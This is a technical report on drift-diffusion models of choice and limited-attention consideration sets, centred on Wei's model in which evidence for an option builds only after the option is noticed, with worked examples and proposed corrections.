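# Drift-diffusion models in which an option must be noticed before evidence for it counts

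## Drift-diffusion models and limited noticing: the background

A drift-diffusion model describes mathematically how a person chooses between two options. The person receives unreliable pieces of evidence over time, keeps a running balance, and chooses an option once the balance favours it strongly enough. The model therefore predicts both which option the person will choose and how long the choice will take. Psychologists developed it for quick judgements, such as whether the dots on a screen are moving left or right. Economists and neuroscientists have since applied it to choices between snacks and other goods.

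The standard model assumes that the person takes in evidence about both options from the start, but outside the laboratory people often miss options altogether. A shopper may buy the second-best television because the best one was on a page they never opened. Economists have a separate family of models in which people choose only among the options they have noticed. *Random Attention Span* (Wei, 2024) combines the two ideas in a drift-diffusion model where evidence for an option builds up only once the person has noticed it. The combined model is hard to judge without knowing the mathematics of both ideas.

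### Evidence, noise and thresholds

Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, trace drift-diffusion models to the Second World War, when George Barnard and Abraham Wald independently worked out how to test a hypothesis without fixing the sample size in advance. The tester keeps sampling until the data favour one hypothesis over the other by a set margin. Psychologists later found that a continuous version of this procedure, the drift-diffusion model, describes how often people answer correctly, and how long they take, in tasks with two possible answers. It remains the common reference point for newer models, as in *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which applies such models to human behaviour in traffic.

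Call the two options a and b. The evidence that the person has gathered for each by time t is

V_a(t) = v(a)t + σW_a(t)

V_b(t) = v(b)t + σW_b(t)

The drift v(a) is the average speed at which evidence for option a grows, and v(b) is the drift of option b. The person prefers the option with the larger drift. The second term in each line is noise, and σ sets its size.

W_a(t) and W_b(t) are Brownian motions, the standard mathematical model of random wandering. A Brownian motion starts at zero and moves without jumps. Over any stretch of time of length s, it changes by a random amount from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and variance s, and this change does not depend on anything that happened before. The motion's typical distance from zero grows with the square root of time, to about 2 after 4 units of time and about 10 after 100.

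The person acts on the difference between the two totals, the net evidence:

Z(t) = V_a(t) − V_b(t) = [v(a) − v(b)]t + σ√2 W(t)

The √2 appears because the two sources of noise are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ². If the difference μ = v(a) − v(b) and σ both equal 1, the net evidence after one unit of time is 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1.4, so b is quite often ahead. After 100 units the average is 100 and the standard deviation only 14, so given enough time the drift is much larger than the noise.

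The person stops before then, as soon as Z(t) reaches a threshold, choosing a at λ and b at −λ. The moment of stopping is the decision time, which economists also call the stopping time. The response time measured in an experiment is longer because it includes seeing the options and pressing a button, so researchers add a separate term for these steps.

What counts as evidence depends on the task. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model*, separate perception tasks, which have an objectively correct answer, from consumption tasks such as picking a snack, where the drift is the difference in how much the person values the two items. The usual reading, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021) adopt in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, is that people need evidence about their own tastes because they don't know this difference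 at first. They discover it from noisy signals, some from the surroundings and some from memory.

### How often the better option wins, and how long it takes

Two short formulas hold when the drifts and the thresholds stay constant and the net evidence starts at zero:

chance of choosing a = 1 / (1 + exp(−μλ/σ²))

mean decision time = (λ/μ) × tanh(μλ/(2σ²))

Here exp is the exponential function and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016) give equivalent expressions in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*. Their noise term applies to the net evidence, so their σ² corresponds to 2σ² here.

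The formulas come from two facts about the moment of stopping. First, the average net evidence at the stop equals μ times the average decision time, a result due to Wald. If P is the chance of choosing a, the net evidence ends at λ with probability P and at −λ otherwise, so its average is λ(2P − 1) and the mean decision time is λ(2P − 1)/μ. Second, the quantity exp(−μZ(t)/σ²) keeps an average of exactly 1 throughout, because the drift pulls it down just as fast as the noise pushes it up. At the stop, therefore,

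P × exp(−μλ/σ²) + (1 − P) × exp(μλ/σ²) = 1

and solving this for P gives the first formula.

With μ = λ = σ = 1, the chance of choosing a is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and the mean decision time is tanh(0.5), or 0.46. The net evidence ends at 1 in 73% of cases and at −1 in 27%, so its average final value is 0.46. Since it grows at an average rate of 1, the first fact implies that the mean decision time is also 0.46.

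Changing one quantity at a time shows what each does.

| Setting | Chance of choosing a | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| μ = λ = σ = 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| larger difference in drift, μ = 2 | 88% | 0.38 |
| higher threshold, λ = 2 | 88% | 1.52 |
| more noise, σ = 2 | 56% | 0.12 |

A larger difference between the options makes the choice both faster and more accurate. A higher threshold gives the same gain in accuracy, but the person waits more than three times as long. Psychologists call this the speed–accuracy trade-off, and they can induce it by telling people to hurry or to be careful. More noise also speeds up the choice, because it quickly carries the net evidence to one threshold or the other, often the wrong one.

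Stopping at a threshold also uses time efficiently. If the person instead chose whichever option the net evidence favored at a fixed time of 0.46, they would pick the better option only 68% of the time, and they would have to wait until 0.76 to reach 73%. Bogacz and colleagues make the general point that no other procedure is faster on average for a given accuracy. A threshold saves time because the person can stop early when strong evidence happens to arrive early.

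Multiplying both drifts, the noise and the threshold by the same factor doesn't change any prediction, so researchers fix one of these quantities by convention, usually the noise. Conventions differ, so a formula with an extra 2 in the exponent often describes the same model, with the noise set to 1 on the net evidence rather than on each option.

In *The Diffusion Decision Model*, Ratcliff and McKoon (2008) also recommend the model only for single-stage decisions that take, on average, less than about 1 to 1.5 seconds. Limited noticing matters most in slower choices, such as an online search that lasts minutes, so combining the two ideas means applying the model outside the range they recommend.

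### Late choices are no more accurate than early ones

With constant drift and constant thresholds, accuracy is the same at every decision time, even though a person who takes longer has gathered more evidence.

The reason is that every path of the net evidence that ends at λ at some time t has a mirror image, the same path flipped upside down, that ends at −λ at the same time. The original is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of exp(μλ/σ²), which depends only on where the path ends. In the worked example this factor is e, so the odds of stopping at λ rather than −λ are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%, whether people stop after 0.1 units of time or after 3.

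Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, prove a more general version, in which accuracy rises, falls or stays level over time exactly as the threshold does. They explain this by two opposing effects. Later choices rest on more evidence, but the people who stopped early did so because their evidence was unusually strong, while those still undecided had weak or mixed evidence. When the threshold is constant, the two effects cancel.

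An unbiased starting point and constant thresholds imply that wrong choices take as long as correct ones, a prediction that Ratcliff and McKoon describe as "almost always contradicted by data". Errors tend to be slower than correct answers when the task is hard or the instructions stress accuracy, and faster when the task is easy or the instructions stress speed.

Researchers have repaired the model in several ways. Roger Ratcliff let the drift vary between trials. Suppose half the trials have μ = 2 and half have μ = 0.2, with λ = σ = 1. Within each half, correct and wrong choices take the same time on average, 0.38 in the easy half and 0.50 in the hard half. But most of the errors come from the hard half, so over all trials errors take 0.47 on average and correct choices 0.43. Letting the starting point vary instead makes errors faster than correct choices, because a process that starts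 close to the wrong threshold can reach it quickly.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki change the threshold instead. Their decision-maker does not know how much the options differ in value. If the net evidence is still near zero after a long time, the options are probably close in value and further thought is not worth the time, so the threshold should eventually shrink towards zero. Later decisions are therefore less accurate on average.

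These repairs matter below because the clean result holds only when the drift is constant, and the drift changes if evidence for one option can start late.

### Choosing among what one has noticed

Models of limited noticing begin from a different source of error, which is that people may never consider a relevant option. Researchers in marketing observed that buyers rarely weigh every brand on the shelf, and called the options a buyer does weigh the consideration set. Economists adopted the term. Most later work builds on the version in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014). An earlier working paper, Manzini and Mariotti (2012), gives the examples of a computer buyer who does not know all the latest models, a doctor short of time who overlooks the relevant disease, and a voter who ignores some candidates whatever their policies. All three can judge perfectly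 well the options they do consider.

The model has two ingredients. The person has a fixed ranking of the options, without ties. And for each option a there is a probability γ(a), strictly between 0 and 1, that the person notices it, independently of the others. The person then chooses the best option they have noticed. So they choose a exactly when they notice a and notice nothing better, and the probability of that is

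p(a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b that the person ranks above a

A person who notices nothing takes a default, such as leaving the shop or not voting.

When there are two options and the person ranks a above b, the formula gives p(a) = γ(a) and p(b) = γ(b)(1 − γ(a)). Suppose the person notices a with probability 0.4 and b with probability 0.9.

| What the person has noticed | Probability | Choice |
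|---|---|---|
| only a | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | a |
| only b | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | b |
| both | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | a |
| neither | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | default |

The person chooses a with probability 0.40 and b with probability 0.54, even though they rank a higher and never choose b after noticing both.

This could not happen in the standard drift-diffusion model, whose choice formula always gives the option with the larger drift a probability above one half. Economists call that formula the logit rule, and under it the odds between two options depend on those two alone. In Manzini and Mariotti's formula, the odds can also depend on other options. Suppose there is a third option c, which the person ranks between a and b and notices half the time. The probability of choosing a stays at 0.40, since c cannot displace something better. The probability of choosing b halves to 0.27, because the person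 now takes b only when they have missed both a and c. The person is now more likely to choose a than b, where before they were less likely to, although their tastes haven't changed. Manzini and Mariotti use this sensitivity to work out both the ranking and the probabilities of noticing from choices across different menus.

The model relies heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the probability of noticing an option does not depend on what else is available. Manzini and Mariotti cite a study of product brands in support, and they show that without some such restriction the model could fit any pattern of choices. The second is that how much people like an option is unrelated to whether they notice it. This is harder to accept, because people look for things they expect to like, and Wei's own model of limited attention allows the two to be related.

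Manzini and Mariotti's model also does not include time, so the probability γ(a) is the same whether the person looks for a second or an hour. Wei's work starts from the observation that the longer people look, the more they are likely to have seen.

### Two kinds of mistake

In both models, people sometimes pick the worse of two options, but for unrelated reasons. In the drift-diffusion model, a person compares both options and is misled by noise, which happens 27% of the time when μ = λ = σ = 1. In the consideration-set model, a person always picks the best option they noticed. In the two-option example, they choose b 54% of the time because they did not notice a.

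A higher threshold or a less noisy signal reduces mistakes from noise, and in the limit removes them. Neither helps someone who has not noticed the better option, unless the extra time taken to reach a higher threshold also gives them a chance to notice it. With constant drift and thresholds, noise alone can never make the worse option more popular than the better one, but limited noticing can make it far more popular if few people notice the better option and everybody notices the worse one.

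So an analyst who assumes the wrong kind of mistake can get the preference backwards. In the two-option example, 6% of people choose nothing and 57% of the rest choose b, although everyone prefers a. An analyst who fitted the standard drift-diffusion model to those choices would estimate μλ/σ² at −0.30 and conclude that people prefer b. Wei makes the same point with fruit. If people choose apples more often than bananas, they may like apples better, or they may not have seen the bananas.

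Real choices probably contain both kinds of mistake. Wei cites an eye-tracking experiment in which Elena Reutskaja and colleagues found that people were very good at choosing the best of the items they had looked at. That favours the consideration-set account. But as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues describe them, the models Reutskaja's team proposed for their data still have people choosing the best item they have found only "up to some noise". Wei's combined model also allows both mistakes, and an observer can't tell from a single wrong choice whether the shopper misjudged the better television or never saw it.

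## How the chance of noticing an option enters the evidence

Wei's combined model, an example in an appendix, changes the drift-diffusion model by making the speed at which evidence for an option grows depend on how likely the person is to have noticed that option. The noise, the two thresholds and the rule for choosing stay the same.

### Who has noticed what

Wei assumes that everyone has noticed at least one option, so at any time t a person has noticed only a, only b, or both. Wei writes the probabilities of these cases as u(a|t), u(b|t) and u(a,b|t). They add up to 1 and together form the attention rule. Anyone who has not noticed a has noticed only b, so the probability that a person has noticed a by time t is 1 − u(b|t), called here the noticing weight of a. The noticing weight of b is 1 − u(a|t).

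These expressions fail if some people have noticed nothing. In the earlier example from Manzini and Mariotti's model, 54% of people had noticed only b and 6% had noticed neither option. The formula gives 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, although only 40% had noticed a. The error is largest at the start of a search, when nobody has noticed anything. At that point u(b|t) is zero, so the formula gives a noticing weight of 1 when the true value is 0. A model that allows for people who have noticed nothing should use u(a|t) + u(a,b|t) instead.

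Wei then assumes time monotonicity. For two options, this means that whenever t is earlier than t′,

u(a|t) ≥ u(a|t′)

u(b|t) ≥ u(b|t′)

u(a,b|t) ≤ u(a,b|t′)

The last line follows from the other two, since the probabilities add up to 1. With two options, time monotonicity means that neither noticing weight ever falls. With three or more, it is a stricter condition. A weight may still stay level forever, so time monotonicity does not guarantee that everyone eventually sees both options.

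Wei presents time monotonicity as ruling out forgetting, but it restricts only the proportions in the population. Suppose half the people have noticed only a and the other half have noticed both a and b. Over the next minute, the people who had noticed both forget b, while the others notice it. Then u(a|t) is 0.5 before and after, and time monotonicity holds, although half the population has forgotten an option.

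The symbol t also changes meaning between the main part of *Random Attention Span* and the appendix. In the main model, the attention rule describes the people who choose at time t. In the appendix, it describes a decision-maker at each moment of the process, whether or not they are about to choose. The two descriptions can differ because people still undecided after five minutes may have noticed more or less than people who chose at that point.

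### From one step of time to a running total

Suppose first that time passes in whole steps. In the standard model, each step adds v(a) to the evidence for a, plus some noise. Wei multiplies v(a) by the noticing weight:

V_a(1) = [1 − u(b|1)] v(a) + σw_a(1)

V_a(2) = V_a(1) + [1 − u(b|2)] v(a) + σw_a(2)

Here w_a(1) and w_a(2) are independent random draws with mean zero and variance 1. After t steps the total is

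V_a(t) = v(a) × [t − (u(b|1) + u(b|2) + … + u(b|t))] + σW_a(t)

(Wei's printed sum starts at time 0, which subtracts one term too many.)

If 60% of people have noticed b at some step and v(b) is 2, the model adds 1.2 to every decision-maker's evidence for b. In a real group, the 60% who had noticed b would add 2 on average, and the other 40% would add nothing. This report calls Wei's method averaged gating, as opposed to random-onset gating, in which each person's evidence for an option starts accumulating only when that person notices it.

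Making the steps shorter and shorter turns the sum into an integral:

V_a(t) = v(a) × [t − ∫u(b|s)ds] + σW_a(t)

V_b(t) = v(b) × [t − ∫u(a|s)ds] + σW_b(t)

Both integrals run from 0 to t. The integral of u(b|s) is the average time, up to t, that people have spent without noticing a. Subtracting it from t gives the average time they have been aware of a, and evidence for a grows at speed v(a) only during that time.

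The net evidence is the difference between the two totals:

Z(t) = [v(a) − v(b)]t + v(b)∫u(a|s)ds − v(a)∫u(b|s)ds + σ√2 W(t)

The term [v(a) − v(b)]t is the average net evidence in the standard model. The term v(b)∫u(a|s)ds is the evidence for b that people have missed by not noticing b, so it pushes the net evidence towards a. Likewise, v(a)∫u(b|s)ds is the missed evidence for a and pushes the net evidence towards b. The noise is as large as in the standard model because Wei does not multiply it by the noticing weight. V_b therefore fluctuates even before a person notices b, which matters for whether an unnoticed option can win.

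At any moment, the drift of the net evidence is

v(a) × [1 − u(b|t)] − v(b) × [1 − u(a|t)]

If everyone has noticed both options, this is the standard drift v(a) − v(b). If people are equally likely to have missed either one, say with probability 0.3 each, the drift is 0.7 times the standard one. Evidence then builds more slowly but still favours the better option on average. Only unequal noticing can turn the drift around. When b is the better option and both drifts are positive, the net evidence moves towards a for as long as

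noticing weight of a / noticing weight of b > v(b) / v(a)

So if b has twice the drift of a, people must be more than twice as likely to have noticed a.

### An example in which the better option starts unseen

Suppose that everyone notices a immediately, and that anyone who has not yet noticed b does so at a constant rate of 1 per unit of time. The chance of still having missed b at time t is then e^(−t), and people take one unit of time on average to notice it. In Wei's notation, u(a|t) = e^(−t) and u(b|t) = 0, so time monotonicity holds. Let v(a) = 1, v(b) = 2 and σ = 1, so b is the better option.

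The average net evidence is

−t + 2(1 − e^(−t))

and its drift is −1 + 2e^(−t). Positive values favour a and negative values favour b.

| Time | Chance of having noticed b | Drift of net evidence | Average net evidence | Average if everyone noticed both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.50 |
| 0.69 | 50% | 0 | 0.31 | −0.69 |
| 1 | 63% | −0.26 | 0.26 | −1.00 |
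| 1.59 | 80% | −0.59 | 0 | −1.59 |
| 3 | 95% | −0.90 | −1.10 | −3.00 |
| 5 | 99% | −0.99 | −3.01 | −5.00 |

At first all the evidence concerns a, so the net evidence moves towards a, the worse option. Because b's drift is twice a's, the average net drift reaches zero when half the people have noticed b, at t = 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). After that the drift favours b, but a stays ahead until t = 1.59, when the average net evidence crosses zero.

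These averages ignore the thresholds. In the full model, many people will have stopped by t = 1.59, and those still deciding are not a typical group. The noise is also large compared with the averages. At t = 0.69, the average lead of a is 0.31, but the standard deviation of the net evidence is 1.18.

The gap between the last two columns grows towards 2 and then stays there. People take one unit of time on average to notice b, and b loses two units of evidence for each unit of time it goes unnoticed. Once nearly everyone has noticed b, its evidence grows at full speed, but the lost evidence is never recovered. In general, if everyone notices a immediately, the final loss is v(b) multiplied by the average time people take to notice b. The loss here would be the same if everyone noticed b at time 1 instead of at random moments.

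This loss matters for longer when the options are closer in value. If v(a) were 1.9 instead of 1, the drift would turn towards b only at t = 3.0, and the average net evidence would not cross zero until t = 20. The better option would then gain only 0.1 per unit of time, so it would need 20 units to recover its loss of 2.

The average net evidence also depends on the length of the steps. With a single step from time 0 to time 1, Wei's discrete formula applies the noticing weight at the end of the step, 0.63, to the whole step. The average net evidence at time 1 is then −0.26, in favour of b, whereas the continuous formula gives 0.26, in favour of a. Ten steps of length 0.1 give 0.20, which is much closer. Simulating the model with long steps would therefore understate b's disadvantage from starting unseen.

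### The size of the drifts matters, as well as the difference

In the standard model, only the difference between the drifts affects behaviour, so drifts of 11 and 12 lead to the same choices and decision times as drifts of 1 and 2. This is no longer true when people can miss an option.

If v(a) = 11 and v(b) = 12 in the same example, with b noticed at rate 1, the average net evidence becomes −t + 12(1 − e^(−t)). The drift now favours a until t = 2.48, and the average does not cross zero until t = 12. With a threshold of 1, nearly everyone would choose a well before then. The difference in drift is the same as before, so in that sense the person prefers b just as strongly, but b now loses 12 units of evidence instead of 2 for each unit of time it goes unnoticed.

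Negative drifts reverse the effect, so that going unnoticed helps an option. Let v(a) = −2 and v(b) = −1, so that b is still better by 1 but the evidence about each option is unfavourable. The drift of the net evidence is −1 − e^(−t), which starts at −2. Net evidence therefore moves towards b twice as fast at first as it would if everyone had noticed both options, because people are gathering unfavourable evidence about a and none about b.

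In Wei's model, an unnoticed option has an average drift of zero. A drift of zero therefore means that the evidence about an option is, on balance, neither good nor bad, a meaning it lacks in the standard model. Wei uses the drifts only to say which option the person prefers, and does not restrict their sign. Anyone fitting the model to data would have to estimate both drifts or justify a choice of zero, whereas the standard model needs only their difference.

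### Salience as a source of noticing

The example assumed that people notice b at rate 1. In a separate example, Wei borrows the mathematics of the drift-diffusion model to derive such probabilities. Each option has a salience score, which measures how strongly it has caught the person's attention so far. The score grows noisily over time, and the option enters the consideration set once the score is high enough.

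Write s for the average speed at which the score grows, the salience drift. Wei uses the letter v for it, but it is separate from the drift of the evidence: a garish package may have a high salience drift and contain a poor product. The score at time t is

st + σB(t)

where B(t) is a Brownian motion. If τ is the noticing threshold, Wei gives the probability that the option is in the consideration set at time t as

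γ(t) = 1 − Φ((τ − st) / (σ√t))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below x. When the salience drift, threshold, noise and time all equal 1, the average score is exactly at the threshold, and γ(1) = 0.50.

Wei's formula gives the probability that the score is above the threshold at time t, which is smaller than the probability that it has reached the threshold by time t. Someone whose score reached the threshold at time 0.5 and then fell back below it has noticed the option, but the formula counts them at time 1 as not considering it. In the drift-diffusion model, by contrast, reaching a threshold is final. *The diffusion model visualizer* gives "Wiener diffusion model with absorbing boundaries" as another name for this model.

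If a score has no drift, then after it first reaches the threshold τ, it is equally likely to be above or below τ at any later time. So for every person whose score is above τ at time t, there is on average one whose score has reached τ and fallen back below it. The chance of having reached τ by time t is therefore exactly twice the chance of being above it at t. Cui (2024) proves this result, known as the reflection principle, in *Brownian Motion with a Pulse*. With τ = σ = t = 1, the chance of having reached τ is 0.32 and the chance of being above it is 0.16.

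A drift makes some of the mirrored paths more likely than others, so the formula needs a correction. Lee and Whitmore (2006), in *Threshold Regression for Survival Analysis*, review models in which an event happens when a hidden process first reaches a boundary. One of their examples is a strike that ends when the distance between management and labour falls to zero. With the signs changed to suit a score that rises to a threshold, their formula is

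F(t) = Φ((st − τ) / (σ√t)) + exp(2sτ/σ²) × Φ((−st − τ) / (σ√t))

The first term equals Wei's γ(t), and the second is the probability that the score has reached the threshold but since fallen below it. With all four quantities equal to 1, the sum is 0.50 + 0.17 = 0.67, so Wei's formula leaves out a quarter of the people who have noticed the option.

Only F(t) rules out forgetting. Under γ(t), a person whose score has just reached the threshold would, absurdly, notice and forget the option infinitely many times in the next instant. This happens because a Brownian motion that starts at zero, with or without drift, crosses zero again within any stretch of time, however short, as Cui shows.

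### When the chance of noticing falls

Wei states that γ(t) rises over time as long as the noticing threshold does not rise, and concludes that the salience model satisfies time monotonicity. The derivative in *Random Attention Span* is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it if the salience drift is negative. For a threshold τ(t) that may change over time, γ(t) rises only while

rate of change of τ(t) < ½ × [τ(t)/t + s]

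With a constant threshold, the left side is zero, so the condition becomes s > −τ/t. This always holds when the salience drift s is positive or zero. When s is negative, it holds only until t = τ/|s|, after which γ(t) falls.

The table compares the two probabilities for τ = σ = 1 and three values of the salience drift.

| Salience drift | Probability | At time 1 | At time 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
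| 1 | above the threshold now | 0.50 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 | has reached the threshold | 0.67 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0 | above the threshold now | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 0 | has reached the threshold | 0.32 | 0.62 | 1 |
| −1 | above the threshold now | 0.023 | 0.006 | 0 |
| −1 | has reached the threshold | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

With a salience drift of −1, γ(t) peaks at 2.3% at time 1 and then declines towards zero, which violates time monotonicity. Such a drift might describe a listing that slides down the page as new ones load above it. The chance of having reached the threshold by time t, F(t), never falls, whatever the drift and however the threshold moves, because reaching it cannot be undone. So Wei's conclusion holds unconditionally if F(t) replaces γ(t).

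Replacing the formula does not guarantee that everyone notices every option. When the drift is negative, Lee and Whitmore give the chance of ever reaching the threshold as exp(−2τ|s|/σ²), which is 0.14 here, so 86% of people would never notice the option. Medical statisticians use this property to model patients who never suffer an event because they are cured. *Regression Analysis of Cure Rate Models with Competing Risks* (2024) does this using the same formula with a threshold of 1 and a negative drift.

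### Putting salience into the example

The salience model and the evidence model are not quite consistent as Wei states them. All salience scores start at zero, so if every noticing threshold is positive, nobody has noticed any option at the start, but the attention rule requires everyone to have noticed at least one. The models are consistent if one option is always noticed. Wei assumes this when analysing data from a lottery experiment, where the default lottery counts as always noticed. In the running example, option a is always noticed.

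Suppose b has a salience drift, a noticing threshold and salience noise all equal to 1. If people notice b when its salience score first reaches the threshold, they take one unit of time on average, as they did when they noticed it at rate 1. The timing differs mainly at the start. By time 0.1, about 10% of people have noticed b in the original example, but only 0.4% in the salience version, because the score takes time to rise. By time 1, the figures are 63% and 67%. The drift of the net evidence turns towards b at t = 0.68 instead of 0.69, and the final loss to b is still 2 because the average time to notice it is the same.

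With Wei's γ(t) and the same salience process, the chance of being above the threshold does not reach one half until t = 1, so the drift favours the worse option for about 50% longer. People now also spend an average of 0.5 time units below the threshold after first reaching it, which raises the average time without b from 1 to 1.5 and the final loss of evidence for b from 2 to 3.

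## Can an option that was never noticed still be chosen?

Under the published equation, an option that is never noticed can still be chosen. The equation sets that option's drift to zero but keeps its noise, which can carry the net evidence to either threshold. This contradicts Wei's commonsense claim, at the end of the example, that if the probability of noticing an option is zero, the net evidence cannot reach its threshold and people never choose it.

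### A 27% chance of choosing the unseen option

Suppose nobody ever notices b. Then u(a|t) = 1 and u(b|t) = 0 at all times, and Wei's net evidence becomes

Z(t) = v(a)t + σ√2 W(t)

This is a standard drift-diffusion model with μ = v(a), so the formula for the two thresholds applies:

chance of choosing b = 1 / (1 + exp(v(a)λ/σ²))

With v(a) = λ = σ = 1, this is 1/(1 + e), or 27%. Wei does not report this figure, which comes from putting these values into the published equation.

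Raising the threshold lowers the chance of choosing an option that was never noticed, but doesn't eliminate it. The chance is 12% with λ = 2 and 0.7% with λ = 5. If the evidence about a is unfavourable, say v(a) = −1, the chance rises to 73%.

The equation treats an option that nobody has noticed exactly like one that everybody has examined and found neither good nor bad.

The net evidence can reach b's threshold in two ways. The evidence for b can rise by chance, even though an unnoticed option provides no evidence, or the evidence for a can fall. A repair to the model must address both.

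### Switching off the noise as well

The obvious repair is to switch off b's noise along with its drift. Evidence for b then stays at zero until someone notices b, and the net evidence is just the evidence for a, v(a)t + σW_a(t). Its variance is half what it was, so the chance of choosing b becomes

1 / (1 + exp(2v(a)λ/σ²))

which is 12% in the example. The remaining 12% are people for whom the noisy evidence about a happened to come out badly. A shopper who has opened only one television's page and read three discouraging reviews reaches −λ, and the model takes this as a decision to buy the other television.

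Averaged gating needs a rule for scaling the noise when only some people have noticed b. If 60% have noticed it, they receive noise of variance σ² and the rest receive none, so the average variance is 0.6σ². The standard deviation of the noise should therefore be multiplied by √0.6, or about 0.77, while the drift is multiplied by 0.6.

Scaling the drift but not the noise is also standard in attentional drift-diffusion models, where the option a person is not looking at counts only in part. In the version in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026), the drift changes whenever the person looks from one option to the other, but the noise does not. This is not a problem in that model because both options are on the screen, gaze switches between them every 0.3 seconds on average, and the model is not meant to rule out choosing the option the person is not looking at.

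### Closing the threshold until the option is noticed

The second repair changes the choice rule. It disables b's threshold until the person notices b, so before then they can stop only by choosing a. Noise therefore cannot cause them to choose an unnoticed option.

If the evidence about a is favourable on average, everyone who never notices b eventually chooses a. Their mean decision time is λ/v(a) by Wald's result, which is 1 in the example. If v(a) is −1 and b adds no noise, only 14% of these people ever reach a's threshold, and the other 86% go on looking forever. A model of this kind must therefore let people give up, for example by leaving the shop.

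Even if the threshold for b stays closed until b is noticed, b's noise can push the net evidence below −λ before then. Suppose everyone notices b at time 1, when the threshold opens. With b's noise on from the start, 29% of people are still undecided at time 1, and a quarter of them already have net evidence below −1. They choose b the instant they notice it, before gathering any evidence about it. With b's noise off until time 1, 33% are still undecided, and only 7% of them choose b at once. So it is better to gate the drift, the noise and the threshold together.

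This repair also requires the time at which each person notices b. Averaged gating does not provide it, because it gives everyone the same partial drift, and a threshold cannot be 60% open. The only clear case is the one in Wei's claim, where the probability of noticing b is zero and the threshold never opens.

### Giving each option its own threshold

The standard drift-diffusion model counts evidence against a as evidence for b, so a disappointing first option can lead to the choice of an unseen second one. A race model avoids this. *Knowing When to Move* contrasts models based on relative evidence, such as drift-diffusion, with race models, in which each option has its own evidence accumulator and the first to reach its threshold determines the choice. The racing diffusion model in *CogFormer* (2026) gives each option its own diffusion process and, unlike drift-diffusion, handles any number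 of options.

In a race model, b's accumulator stays at zero until the person notices b. Since the threshold is above zero, the person can't choose b before noticing it. When the person notices b, its accumulator starts from zero however low a's accumulator is, so the person never chooses b at the instant of noticing it.

However, a race model prevents an unnoticed option from being chosen only if that option's accumulator does not start. If only its drift is set to zero, noise can still carry the accumulator to the threshold. For example, when both thresholds are 1 and v(a) = σ = 1, an unnoticed b reaches its threshold before a does in about 25% of cases, almost as often as in Wei's model.

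The table compares the versions when nobody ever notices b and v(a) = λ = σ = 1.

| Version | Chance of choosing b | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Wei's equation: b's drift off, noise on | 27% | 0.46 |
| b's drift and noise off | 12% | 0.76 |
| b's threshold closed | 0% | 1.00 |
| race, b's drift off, noise on | 25% | 0.77 |
| race, b's accumulator off | 0% | 1.00 |

Decisions take longer in the versions that work because people who would have reached b's threshold by chance have to keep accumulating evidence until they reach a's.

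A race is also slower than a drift-diffusion model at the same accuracy once the person has noticed both options. If v(a) = 1 and v(b) = 0, the race with thresholds of 1 picks the better option 75% of the time and takes 0.77 on average. A drift-diffusion model with a threshold of 1.1 is equally accurate but takes only 0.55, because it uses evidence against one option as evidence for the other. Bogacz and colleagues' result on the efficiency of drift-diffusion implies that some loss of speed is unavoidable in a race.

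### When being overlooked helps a bad option

An option with a negative drift is more likely to be chosen if it goes unnoticed. Let v(a) = 1 and v(b) = −1. If everyone notices both options at once, the drift of the net evidence is 2, and the probability of choosing b is 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. If nobody notices b, Wei's equation replaces its drift of −1 with zero, and the probability rises to 27%.

Switching off b's noise while b is unnoticed helps only partly. With v(b) = −1, b's chance of being chosen is 12% whether or not people notice it, because halving the variance when b is unnoticed has the same effect as doubling the drift when b is noticed. But with v(b) = −2, the chance is 5% if people notice b and still 12% if they don't. If an unnoticed option's threshold is closed, or its accumulator does not start, its chance is zero, so noticing it cannot lower that chance.

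### Steering attention: "Attention Please!"

In *Attention Please!*, Gossner, Steiner and Stewart (2020) study how drawing attention to an item, as an advertiser might, affects its chance of being chosen. In each period, the decision-maker looks at one item, and their assessment of it changes at random, in a way that depends on its true value. Their assessments of the other items do not change, so this model gates both drift and noise.

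Each item has an upper and a lower threshold. The person accepts an item and stops when its assessment reaches the upper threshold, and rejects an item when its assessment falls to the lower one. A person who rejects every item takes an outside option, such as buying nothing. If the person never looks at an item, its assessment stays at its starting value, between the two thresholds, so the person can never accept it. Wei's claim is therefore true in this version of the model.

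The main result is that steering attention towards an item never lowers its chance of being chosen, even if it is worse than every other item and worse than buying nothing. The person also chooses it sooner, and chooses the other items less often and later. The chance of buying nothing does not change.

Each item is like a deck of cards in a fixed order, where each card shows one signal about the item. Attention only determines which deck the person draws from next, so an item's own deck determines whether it would reach its upper or lower threshold first. If every deck leads to rejection, the person rejects every item, regardless of the order in which they attend to them. If exactly one deck leads to acceptance, the person chooses that item. Attention affects the choice only when two or more decks lead to acceptance, because the person takes whichever item reaches its upper threshold first.

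For example, suppose there is a good item and a bad one, and a person finishes with one before looking at the other. Each signal is correct with probability 0.7. The person accepts an item once favourable signals outnumber unfavourable ones by two, and rejects it once they are two behind. A person who examines the good item accepts it with probability 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, and a person who examines the bad item accepts it with probability 15.5%.

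| Outcome | Looks at the bad item first | Looks at the good item first |
|---|---|---|
| chooses the bad item | 15.5% | 2.4% |
| chooses the good item | 71.4% | 84.5% |
| chooses neither | 13.1% | 13.1% |

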